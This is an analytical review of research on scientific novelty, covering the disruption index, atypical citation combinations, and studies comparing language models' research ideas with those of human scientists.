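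Watson and Crick's paper is a clearer case of replacement. In 1953, Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed that DNA was a triple helix, and within a year the double helix made their model obsolete. The paper's atypicality score is just above zero.

The authors also scored nine landmark papers that the editors of *Nature* chose for the journal's 150th anniversary. Together the two lists contain 17 different papers with an atypicality score. Eight of them (47%) have tail novelty, close to the 46% that the authors found among all papers. In this small sample, breakthroughs were about as likely as papers in general to cite an atypical combination of journals. The nominated papers have very high disruption scores, but the survey asked for departures from earlier work, which the index is meant to detect.

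### An earlier study that reached the opposite conclusion

Lin and Wu had previously studied the same question with James Evans and found that atypical papers were *more* disruptive. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* reported that 61% of highly atypical papers disrupted earlier work, compared with 36% of conventional ones. The disruption index typically took ten years to settle, because early readers tend to cite a paper together with its sources and later readers often cite it alone.

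Watson and Crick's paper was the main example there too, but as a case of atypical combination. It cited the *Journal of Geophysical Research* alongside the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, a pair with a z-score of −26.7. The paper's median z-score was 4.8, very low for a scientific paper, while the contrasting example, David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, had a median of 266.3. Watson and Crick's disruption index rose from 0.2 in the first year to nearly 0.8 after ten. Baltimore's fell to −0.45 within five years and stayed there, though both papers led to Nobel Prizes.

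Both statistical results can be right, because they concern different papers. The earlier study's "highly atypical" papers have a median z-score below zero, so most of their journal pairs are atypical. Only 2.3% of papers are in this group. The newer study ranks papers by the 10th percentile of their z-scores alone, and nearly half of all papers have tail novelty. The small group of thoroughly atypical papers could be disruptive even if, across all of science, papers with a more atypical tail tend to be less disruptive. The newer study may also rank papers that cite very large journals as more atypical, since only journal pairs with large counts can have z-scores far below zero.

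The interpretations do conflict. Lin, Evans and Wu asked whether a scientist could start a new direction by citing closely linked sources and fighting the consensus, and answered "Rarely". Turing is now Lin and Wu's chief example of someone who did. In *Displacing Science* (2024), an earlier version of the displacement study, Lin, Wu and Li write that the old results were consistent with the new ones but they had misinterpreted the old ones. The old results were also weak, with a correlation of −0.05 between a paper's median z-score and its disruption index, so one explains about 0.25% of the variation in the other.

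A separate team, Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), later found evidence that favours the older interpretation. In *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, they analysed 53.8 million papers and checked whether each paper's references cited one another. Papers that cited unconnected references were more disruptive, even after the team controlled for the atypicality of their journal pairs and for the age and citation counts of the references. These papers also received fewer citations, and received them later. Combining previously unconnected work may therefore help a paper displace its sources, even if combining work from distant journals doesn't.

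### Objections to the disruption index

All these findings depend on the index, which can give high scores to minor work. Li and colleagues checked their measure of topic similarity using a 1972 paper that improved a chemical method for identifying lichens. The paper's index is 0.31, which puts it in the top 1% of all papers. It may well have replaced the earlier version of the method, but few people would call it a breakthrough.

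Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper cited only three times can score 0.33. This happens if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites one of them, giving D = (2 − 1) / 3. They also re-examined data from a 2026 article in *Science* and found that the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. They suspect that the index partly reflects the referencing habits of small or poorly funded research systems.

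The number of references in a paper is a more general problem. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) accepts that growing reference lists and citation counts bias the index, but warns that controlling for references can also mislead. Large teams may be less disruptive partly because they cite more, in which case controlling for references would remove a real effect. In *Displacing Science*, the share of papers with a positive index fell from about 50% in 1965 to 20% in 2020. With team size, references and citations held constant, it fell only from 25% to 21%.

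*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) defends the index, D, by showing that the length of a paper's reference list no longer affects D when d and b are held fixed. But this is nearly true by definition, because D is approximately d / (1 + b). A longer list can still lower d, since it gives later authors more sources to cite alongside the paper.

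*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) provides the most direct test. It used 10.7 million papers, including several hundred linked to Nobel Prizes and other honours, and calculated how often each measure ranked a random honoured paper above a random other paper. Guessing would give 0.5. Over five kinds of honour, the disruption index averaged 0.47 and citation counts averaged 0.95. A variant of the index that treats a later paper as building on the old sources only if it cites at least five of them scored 0.81. But adding any of the eight indices tested to citation counts improved the results little or not at all.

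Prizes don't only reward displacement, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge and Baltimore's paper shows. But premise 1 is about breakthroughs, so if the index can't pick out recognised ones, its negative relation with atypicality is weak evidence that atypical combinations don't produce breakthroughs. The nominated papers are better evidence, and they suggest that combining sources in an atypical way is one route to a breakthrough, but not the only one.

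Li and colleagues also think that language models are good at recombination, which they consider the less important skill, but poorly suited to challenging dominant ideas. They have little evidence for this. The experiments in *Displacing Science* used language models to measure distances between the fields that human papers cite, not to propose ideas. Models do tend to favour joining ideas when people ask them for proposals, but this doesn't show that they are unable to challenge dominant ones. Replacing a method also means solving a known problem better, which is often easier to test than whether an unusual combination is worth pursuing.

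### Papers that surprise language models

Zhang and Evans measured surprise by the perplexity of abstracts instead of using reference lists. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. The papers were too new for the models to have memorised them, and those used with Meta's Llama-3-8B dated from April 2023 onwards. The rank correlation between any two models' perplexities was at least 0.93.

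Human experts' judgments broadly matched the models' perplexity scores. Eleven scientists named 33 papers that had surprised them and 20 that had not. For OLMo-7B, a small open model, the average perplexity was 16.2 for the surprising papers and 10.4 for the unsurprising ones. The average for all papers was 10.6, so the models' scores separated surprising papers from ordinary ones, but the unsurprising papers were not especially predictable.

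The link to later impact is less certain than the study's title suggests. In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common in the most and least prestigious journals than in the rest. Conference papers that won awards had higher perplexity than those that didn't, but the correlation between perplexity and reviewers' ratings was as low as 0.03 for some models. Early citations rose with perplexity up to a point and then fell sharply. Most of the papers are too recent to know their long-term influence, which Zhang and Evans infer from signs such as awards, prestigious journals and citations from other fields.

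The probability that a model produces a given text of t tokens is 1/PPLᵗ, where PPL is the text's perplexity. If two abstracts are each 200 tokens long, the surprising one, with a perplexity of 16.2, is more than 10³⁸ times less likely than the unsurprising one, with a perplexity of 10.4. But even the unsurprising abstract has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰³, and a model can express an idea without reproducing a particular abstract word for word. The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and the perplexity of one text is a poor guide to that sum. Zhang and Evans also scored each abstract without a prompt, whereas the right prompt can make a rare idea fairly probable.

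Wording can raise perplexity too. Zhang and Evans give the example of an abstract on how liquids turn to glass, which contains the phrase "distortions-sensitive". The phrase is among the least probable 0.2% of the text they examined from that journal, and some of this must come from the awkward plural. In their synonym test, they replaced up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts, which left the sentence structure and most of the technical vocabulary unchanged. A radical idea can also appear in plain words. Zhang and Evans note that a breakthrough in experimental technique, or a valuable new dataset, might not have a surprising abstract.

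Improbable text can also be wrong. Ordinary research articles had an average perplexity of 9.2 under Llama-3-8B, compared with 11.0 for the papers behind *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs of 2024 and 12.1 for research articles that journals later retracted. Pushing a model towards less probable text might therefore make its output more like breakthrough papers, but it would make it at least as much like retracted ones.

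## Models and researchers given the same earlier papers

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave models the earlier work that scientists had started from in 11,683 published papers, then compared the models' ideas with the scientists'. The models proposed joining separate lines of work far more often than the scientists had, but they kept joining them in the same way.

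### How the comparison worked

About half of the papers came from the three main machine learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and picked the four to eight earlier works that most directly shaped it. It was told to leave out classics, standard tools and papers cited only in passing, as well as any work if the authors would probably have had the same idea without it.

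These reconstructed reading lists seem fairly accurate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked a similar procedure for a follow-up paper, *IdeaAnchor*, by writing to the papers' authors. They received replies for 20 papers. The lists covered 93.7% of the works the respondents credited, and the respondents thought only 3 of the 134 listed works were unimportant.

Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of the earlier works, without the published paper, and each wrote one new idea. An idea had two parts, a motivation and a method. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each part one main label. The seven labels for motivations, or "opportunity patterns", are:

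- a puzzle or contradiction
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- a lack of evidence or measurement
- a bridge between disconnected literatures, methods or bodies of evidence
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of resources such as data or computing power

The seven labels for methods, or "method paradigms", are synthesis, extending the scope of earlier work, making something more robust, formal derivation, empirical mapping, building an artifact, and optimization or search. In synthesis, the main contribution is integrating or reconciling separate lines of work.

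Chen and colleagues compared the resulting distributions with two measures. Total variation distance is the share of one source's ideas that would need a different label for the two distributions to match:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

where p(c) and q(c) are the shares of the two sources' ideas with label c. Normalized entropy shows how evenly one source's ideas spread over the k available labels:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ k

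It is 1 if every label is equally common and 0 if all ideas have the same label.

Suppose ten human ideas are split 4, 3, 3 across three labels, and ten model ideas are split 8, 1, 1. The total variation distance is ½ (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4, so four of the model's ten ideas would need a different label to match the human split. Entropy divided by its maximum is 1.571 / 1.585 = 0.99 for the human ideas and 0.922 / 1.585 = 0.58 for the model's.

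### Mostly bridges

Bridging was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Source | Entropy of motivations | Entropy of methods | Bridging, machine learning | Bridging, natural science | Synthesis, machine learning | Synthesis, natural science |
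|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 0.926 | 0.920 | 14.0% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.874 | 58.8% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 | 0.879 | 58.7% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 0.734 | 73.8% | 24.3% | 59.9% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.642 | 0.828 | 71.5% | 38.1% | 46.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 | 0.814 | 71.9% | 54.2% | 37.8% | 19.5% |
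| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.550 | 0.735 | 82.3% | 45.2% | 51.1% | 11.3% |

The models' excess of bridging ideas explains almost all of the difference between their motivations and those of scientists. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the largest distance from the human distribution, 0.521. Its share of bridging ideas was 64.2%, which is 52.1 percentage points above the human share. For the other models too, the gap in bridging share is within one percentage point of the reported distance. Bridging was therefore the only motivation that the models used much more often than scientists did.

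The models used synthesis much less often in the natural sciences than in machine learning. It was the method in at most 19.5% of any model's natural-science ideas, and in 8.8% for two of the models, compared with 35.5% to 59.9% in machine learning. The natural-science shares are still well above the human share of 3.4%. For breakthroughs in chemistry or biology, the natural-science figures are more relevant than the pooled ones.

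Larger models were not reliably closer to the human distribution. GPT-OSS-120B was further from it than GPT-OSS-20B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was further than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two closest models on motivations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, date from February 2026. None of the nine models tested is among the strongest now available, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

### Why the true gap may be smaller

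The prompt pushed the models towards combining existing ideas. It described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". The prompt used to extract the researchers' ideas asked for the innovation, the key insight and the departure from prior work. Some of the contrast between combining and departing may therefore come from the difference between the prompts.

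Chen and colleagues tested part of this by removing the word "synthesize" and its variants from the models' prompt. Bridging fell from 49.7% to 44.9% of ideas for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so removing the word made little difference. But the new prompt still gave the models a list of papers and asked for one coherent idea that those papers left room for, which is close to asking for a combination. The researchers did not try telling a model to replace something or to ignore most of the list.

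The researchers' ideas had also survived months of experiments, discussion and peer review, while each model answered once and could not revise. Scientists given ten minutes and six abstracts might, like the models, propose combining two of them. A fairer test would ask scientists for their first idea, or let the models run experiments and drop the ideas that failed.

The automatic labels are a smaller concern. Two of the researchers checked the labels for 150 papers and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4-mini, with a kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These figures somewhat overstate the labels' reliability, because the checkers saw the model's label before judging it and had used the same 150 papers to design the categories. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models being compared. Still, labelling errors would have to be very large to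 turn a human-like 12% into 47%.

### More thinking and more reading

The two models tested were less likely to get past their first thought when they produced a long chain of reasoning before answering. With this thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B's share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and the entropy of its motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of bridging ideas rose from 52.2% to 59.1%.

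Abstracts leave out most of a paper's technical detail, so Chen and colleagues also had the two models read and summarise the full text of the earlier works before proposing an idea. On a sample of 1,000 papers, the number of bridging ideas rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The lack of detail in the abstracts was evidently not the reason the models proposed so many bridging ideas.

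### A stock recipe

Models combined ideas much more than scientists did here, which seems to conflict with premise 2, since it implies that models should be poor at unusual combinations. They did so because proposing a combination is a very predictable response to a list of papers. A model can respond to any list by noting that two approaches have developed separately and proposing a framework that integrates them.

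To see how uniform the ideas were, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each one to a single sentence without technical terms, then counted the main verbs. They did this for ideas from the published papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Main verb | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Unify | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Replace | 9.13% | 0.92% |
| Decouple | 2.33% | 0.21% |

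"Decouple" here means separating two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one. "Replace" mostly refers to replacing one component of a method, so its rarity is only weak evidence that models avoid displacing a field's dominant idea.

The models also tended to integrate fashionable concepts. They accounted for 95% of the uses of "multi-omics integration" (combining several kinds of large-scale biological data) and 93% of the uses of "diffusion policy" (a technique for controlling robots). Two of the three sources of ideas were models, so their share would have been 67% if all three had used a concept equally often. Human ideas more often involved narrower topics, such as the trajectories of moving objects or how a particular molecule binds.

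A stock recipe can still produce specific ideas. GPT-5.4-mini rated how precisely each idea identified a limiting factor, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60, the published papers 2.56, and Qwen3-8B 1.76. The annotator also flagged 20.6% of Qwen's ideas as superficial stitching, compared with 0.1% of Claude's. Claude's proposals were specific and polished, but nearly half were still bridges, a pattern that someone judging them one at a time would probably miss.

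Many of the bridges may also rest on fewer papers than they appear to. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave open models eight papers at a time. To measure each paper's influence on the resulting idea, they deleted that paper, kept the idea's wording fixed, and recorded how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted at each position. They measured this separately for the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers had the largest effect on all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper did. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, the first one listed received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

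Chen and colleagues found something similar by measuring how close each idea was in meaning to the works on its reading list. The human ideas were close to several of the works, while the models' ideas leaned more towards one or two. The design of this comparison favours the humans, because the lists contain the works that had shaped the human idea. The deletion experiment avoids that problem but includes no human ideas for comparison, and a scientist's idea may also owe most to one or two papers.

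### Whether the combinations were atypical

These results don't show whether the models' combinations were atypical. Chen and colleagues computed no z-scores, and such scores would have been hard to interpret because the papers on each list were closely related and a real paper had already drawn on all of them together. The test shows what kind of idea a model proposes when given closely related papers, but not whether it would look for distant ones.

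The bridging label also can't replace a z-score, because it records only the justification given for an idea. That justification can be "these two literatures are disconnected" even when hundreds of papers have already paired them. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) also notes that a new pair of concepts doesn't have to come with an atypical pair of journals.

The models tend to choose popular concepts, which suggests that their combinations are conventional but doesn't prove it. Two popular concepts are expected to appear together often by chance, so a pair that researchers seldom combine would score as highly atypical.

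No published study appears to have applied a reference-pair index to ideas written by models. The closest study, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), removed citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models chose older papers than the original authors had, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. The researchers they chose were also further from the original authors in the co-authorship network. This greater distance is a weak sign of breadth, because a model has no collaborators to favour.

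A proper test is feasible, and most of the tools exist:

1. Researchers would give a model a searchable database of real papers and ask for an idea with a fixed number of references, the same number as in a matched human paper. The number should be large. Six references make only 15 pairs, so the 10th percentile is close to the second-lowest score and one odd citation can decide it. Thirty references make 435 pairs.
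2. They would compute the scores of journal pairs from earlier years only and apply the same scores to both sides. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) scores later papers against a fixed past in this way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) uses a related measure of atypical sources that needs less computation and has a less skewed distribution. A second baseline within each discipline would meet the objection from Bradley and colleagues.
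3. They would delete each reference in turn, as Wang and colleagues did, and discard those that had no effect on the idea, to guard against stray citations. For the human papers, the reconstructed reading lists could serve as a similar filter.
4. They would then compare the two sides' median and 10th-percentile scores, and the share of ideas that have both a conventional core and tail novelty.

The database in the first step is essential because models invent references. Liu and colleagues matched 86.7% of the human citations to a real record, but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models'. Models' preference for famous papers is harder to deal with. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that models cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields were between 50 and 100. Famous papers tend to appear in large journals,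 whose pairs get the most extreme z-scores, so a model could look very atypical or very conventional just because it cites famous work. Matching the papers cited by models and humans on citation counts would reduce this problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the citation lists of model proposals with those of human papers, though only by how many sources they share, so its data might be a good place to start.

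### How alike the models' answers are

Given the same reading list, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical in meaning. The human idea was less similar to the models' ideas, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.78 for DeepSeek. The models' ideas may have been more alike partly because both models answered the same prompt in the same format. There was also no second human idea for comparison, so it is unclear how similar two scientists' ideas would be.

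The best-known evidence that models give similar answers has the same weakness. *Artificial Hivemind* had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The paper compared these scores only with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2.

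Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The rest used many other images, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

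Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. One test asked for unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. Individually, the models' answers were slightly more original than the people's, at 0.711 compared with 0.696. But the models' answers were more alike, with an average distance of 0.459 between two models' answers and 0.738 between two people's. Models tended to write longer answers, which can inflate similarity, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only one-word answers. The gap was then smaller, with average distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people.

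Demanding bold answers and promising the model $200 for the top score raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576. Even demanding bland and unoriginal answers raised it to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from simply changing the prompt. The models were from 2024, and thinking of uses for a fork is very different from doing research.

Two studies used tasks closer to real research. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that 12 leading models proposed similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave research agents sets of five papers as starting points. The average distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers, a fairly small gap. Pairing ideas from different models raised the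 agents' average only to 0.570. These distances depend heavily on subject matter, so models could cover nearly as many subjects as scientists while making the same kind of proposal about each.

Giving a language model different papers to read increases the variety of its ideas more than asking it again does. Wang and colleagues collected 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics, using five methods of choosing the papers. When a model read the same eight papers each time, its ideas were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than when it read nothing. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods produced 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than no reading. The fifth made almost no difference because it followed chains of citations, so its sets of papers resembled one another. Without any reading, models released in 2026 also produced somewhat more varied ideas than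 their 2025 predecessors, which suggests that the lack of variety is not a fixed property of language models.

### Training on how scientists used their sources

*IdeaAnchor* is the most direct attempt to teach models how scientists get from earlier papers to a new idea. For each of about 14,000 published papers, the team had a language model write down what role each earlier work had played in it, how those works related to each other, and a checklist of things a good proposal should do. One item might be whether the proposal identifies a particular gap between theory and practice. In the most successful version, the model being trained wrote proposals from the earlier works alone and received a reward for each checklist item they satisfied.

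On 924 papers from a later conference, training raised the share of satisfied items from 10.9% to 24.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.1% to 54.2% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. After training, Qwen3.5-9B beat the commercial models in the comparison. Models trained only on natural-science papers also improved on machine learning papers, so they had learned something more general than facts about one field. Letting a model consult the full text of the earlier papers added detail to its proposals but rarely changed which gap they addressed.

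It is unclear whether this training weakens the bridging habit. *IdeaAnchor* measures how well a proposal fits the checklist from one published paper, but doesn't report how many proposals are bridges or how varied they are. The training could even strengthen the habit, since the notes on each paper explain how its sources fit together and the checklist rewards proposals that draw on those sources. Using one published paper as the target for each reading list may also teach the model that there is one right answer. The team suggests measuring diversity directly and giving each reading list several targets, all of them papers that grew out of the same sources.

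Other researchers reward variety or unpredictability itself. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains models for both quality and diversity and tests them on scientific ideas, using test sets that don't overlap with the training data. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to depart from structured, predictable reasoning while it develops a research proposal. Both papers assume that the stock recipe comes from training and that further training can change it. The checklist results make that plausible, because a small model learned to make different proposals from the same abstracts.

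## Whether models can reach ideas that researchers published later

The reading lists in Chen and colleagues' test helped the models, because somebody had already picked out the works that belonged together. Other tests don't give this help. They limit a model to what researchers knew by a certain date and compare its ideas with those researchers published later. Models seldom reach the later ideas, but researchers seldom have the same idea as one another either, so this is weaker evidence against the models' originality than it may seem.

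### Comparing 90,000 proposals with the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste* covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems (ways to train and run models efficiently), code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. For each area, the team built a library of papers published through 2025. AI agents running on six language models searched these libraries and wrote research proposals that could cite only the papers they had found. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the 11,566 papers released in these areas between January and August 2026.

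The first comparison, citation matching, uses reference lists. The similarity between a proposal and a paper is the number of works that both cite, divided by the number that either cites. If each cites 20 works and they share 4, the similarity is 4/36, or 0.11. Each proposal's score is its similarity to the closest paper, and each paper's score is its similarity to the closest proposal. The final figure is the harmonic mean of the average proposal score and the average paper score. A batch of proposals therefore scores well only if the proposals resemble real papers and together cover most of the field.

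The second comparison, idea matching, uses abstracts. A language model summarised each one under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judged, heading by heading, whether a human paper agreed with any of the five proposals most similar to it. Agreement on a heading is worth −log₂ *p* points, where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that agree on that heading with another 2026 paper. In machine learning systems, 42.6% of papers shared their motivation with a similar paper and 4.0% shared their approach, so a shared motivation is worth 1.2 points and a shared approach is worth 4.6. A paper's score is the fraction of available points that the proposals earned.

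The human level, measured by comparing the 2026 papers with one another, is low, at 16% to 21% for citations, depending on the area, and 11% to 14% for ideas. The models averaged about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no batch reached half the human level on either measure. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the target papers, but this doesn't seem to have helped. They averaged 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models.

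Giving the agents more information made little difference. Some received only the definition of their area, while others received a topic, an overview of the most common tasks and methods, or access to other agents' proposals. Agents given the overview had the lowest citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons. Topics and access to other proposals led four of the models to cite up to three times as diversely as researchers do, but hardly brought their ideas closer to the researchers' ideas. Generating more proposals didn't close the gap either. When the team raised the number for two of the models from 300 to the number of human papers, up to 17 times as many, matching rose slowly and then levelled off.

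*IdeaTaste* labelled the task and method in each document on automated research, then compared the human papers with an equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents that could read one another's work covered most of the tasks and most of the methods that researchers had used. They also produced more distinct pairs of task and method than researchers did, 3,441 compared with 2,871. But their pairs included only about half of the researchers' pairings, weighted by how often researchers used each one. *IdeaTaste* doesn't measure how rare the pairs were in earlier literature, so the pairs that only the agents produced could be atypical combinations or just unpopular ones.

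Even when a proposal and a paper addressed the same problem, they usually solved it differently. Some large language models consist of many "experts", and a component called the router activates a few of them for each token. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory slows the model down. A 2026 paper proposed training the router to favour experts it had used recently. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B was to keep the router unchanged, predict which experts the model would need next, and load them early. Another of its proposals took nearly the same approach as the paper.

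### Whether a good idea has to match

A breakthrough would barely affect these scores. A 2026 paper whose idea changed its field would count once among thousands, the same as any other paper. Idea matching also favours ideas that many people are about to propose, and a breakthrough may be one that nobody else was about to have. *IdeaTaste* presents matching as a description of what researchers chose to do, and acknowledges that a low score doesn't by itself mean low quality.

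The human level is also hard for the agents to reach for reasons unrelated to imagination. One research group can publish two papers on the same project. Researchers writing in 2026 could also react to models and datasets released that year, while the agents had access to nothing after 2025.

Expert ratings show that idea matching can be a poor guide to quality. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives these ratings beside each model's idea matching, averaged over the four areas for agents that could read one another's proposals.

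| Source | Idea matching | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 | 58.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 | 61.7 |

The models that matched more human ideas generally received worse ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and received by far the worst ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest and received ratings close to those of the human papers. This may be because a vague proposal matches more papers than a precise one. There were only 16 proposals per model, so small differences in the ratings mean little, but nothing here suggests that models that match more human ideas have better ideas.

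The team also asked whether models find good directions that researchers have overlooked. Half of the reviewed proposals had no counterpart among the 2026 papers. Reviewers gave these 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that matched a paper. Human papers without a counterpart scored higher than those with one, at 72.4 compared with 69.0. The team concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked.

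That is probably right on average, but the evidence is thin. The two groups of proposals had nearly the same overall ratings, at 37.9 and 39.2. Reviewers guessed that AI had written the document in 86% of their reviews of proposals, so the review was hardly blind. The comparison of expected success also favours the papers, because published ideas have usually passed their authors' own tests. And a low average is weak evidence about the best proposals. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and thought it was a human paper.

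### How much guidance a model needs

*IdeaTaste* counts how often a model's ideas match, so it can't distinguish a model that nearly had an idea from one that was nowhere close. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measure how much help a model needs to reach one particular later idea. Their method resembles the game of Twenty Questions, with a price on each answer:

1. The model under test, called the generator, asks a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to every possible answer.
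2. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the target paper and picks one of the answers. The generator learns nothing else from it.
3. The generator pays −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it had given to that answer. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three.
4. After as many questions as it likes, the generator submits an idea. A third model judges whether it is the same idea as the paper's. If the judge would accept it with probability *q*, the generator pays a further −log₂ *q* bits.

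The total is the compression cost, *K*. The researchers illustrate it with ResNet, an influential design for image-recognition networks in which each block learns only a correction to its input, and a shortcut passes the input on unchanged. The first question is which field the idea belongs to, and the generator gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30 = 1.74 bits. Two more answers, with a combined probability of about 0.02, add 5.64 bits. The generator then submits the idea of learning corrections with shortcuts, and the judge accepts it with probability 1. So *K* = 7.38 bits. The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is the same in the real tests.

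Wen and colleagues prove that the cost also sets a minimum on how likely the model is to have the idea with no help at all:

P(unguided success) ≥ E[2⁻ᴷ] ≥ 2^(−E[*K*])

Here E means the average over guided runs. In an unguided run, the generator asks its questions in the same way but draws each answer at random, using the probabilities it has just assigned. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix all the other random choices in the generator's reasoning. The chance that it draws exactly the answers the guide would have picked is the product of their probabilities. Since each answer costs −log₂ *p*, this product is 2 to the power of minus the total cost of the answers.
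2. If it draws those answers, its reasoning follows the same path and ends in the same idea, which the judge accepts with probability *q*. The chance of success is therefore at least 2⁻ᴷ.
3. Guided runs vary in cost, so the bound is the average of 2⁻ᴷ. This is never smaller than 2 to the power of minus the average cost, because 2⁻ᴷ is a convex function of *K*. If half the runs cost 10 bits and half cost 20, the average of 2⁻ᴷ is about 1 in 2,000, while the average cost of 15 bits gives only 1 in 33,000.

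For the ResNet example, the minimum is 2^(−7.38), or 0.6%. A model with those probabilities would propose the idea unprompted at least once in about 167 attempts, on average.

The theorem is useful because nobody could measure very small chances directly. If a model produces an idea once in a trillion attempts, measuring that rate would take trillions of attempts. A guided run needs at most a few dozen questions, and the proof holds however clever the guide is.

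### Converting the results into probabilities

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 deep learning papers released between May and September 2026. Each paper had topped a popular daily list, and the team removed any that a model could recall from its title. The median number of bits per paper was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3, an open model. An ensemble that picks one of the three best models at random had a median of 55.8 bits. Choosing between three models adds only log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, and the ensemble lowers the median by much more than that because a paper that is hard for one model is sometimes easier for another.

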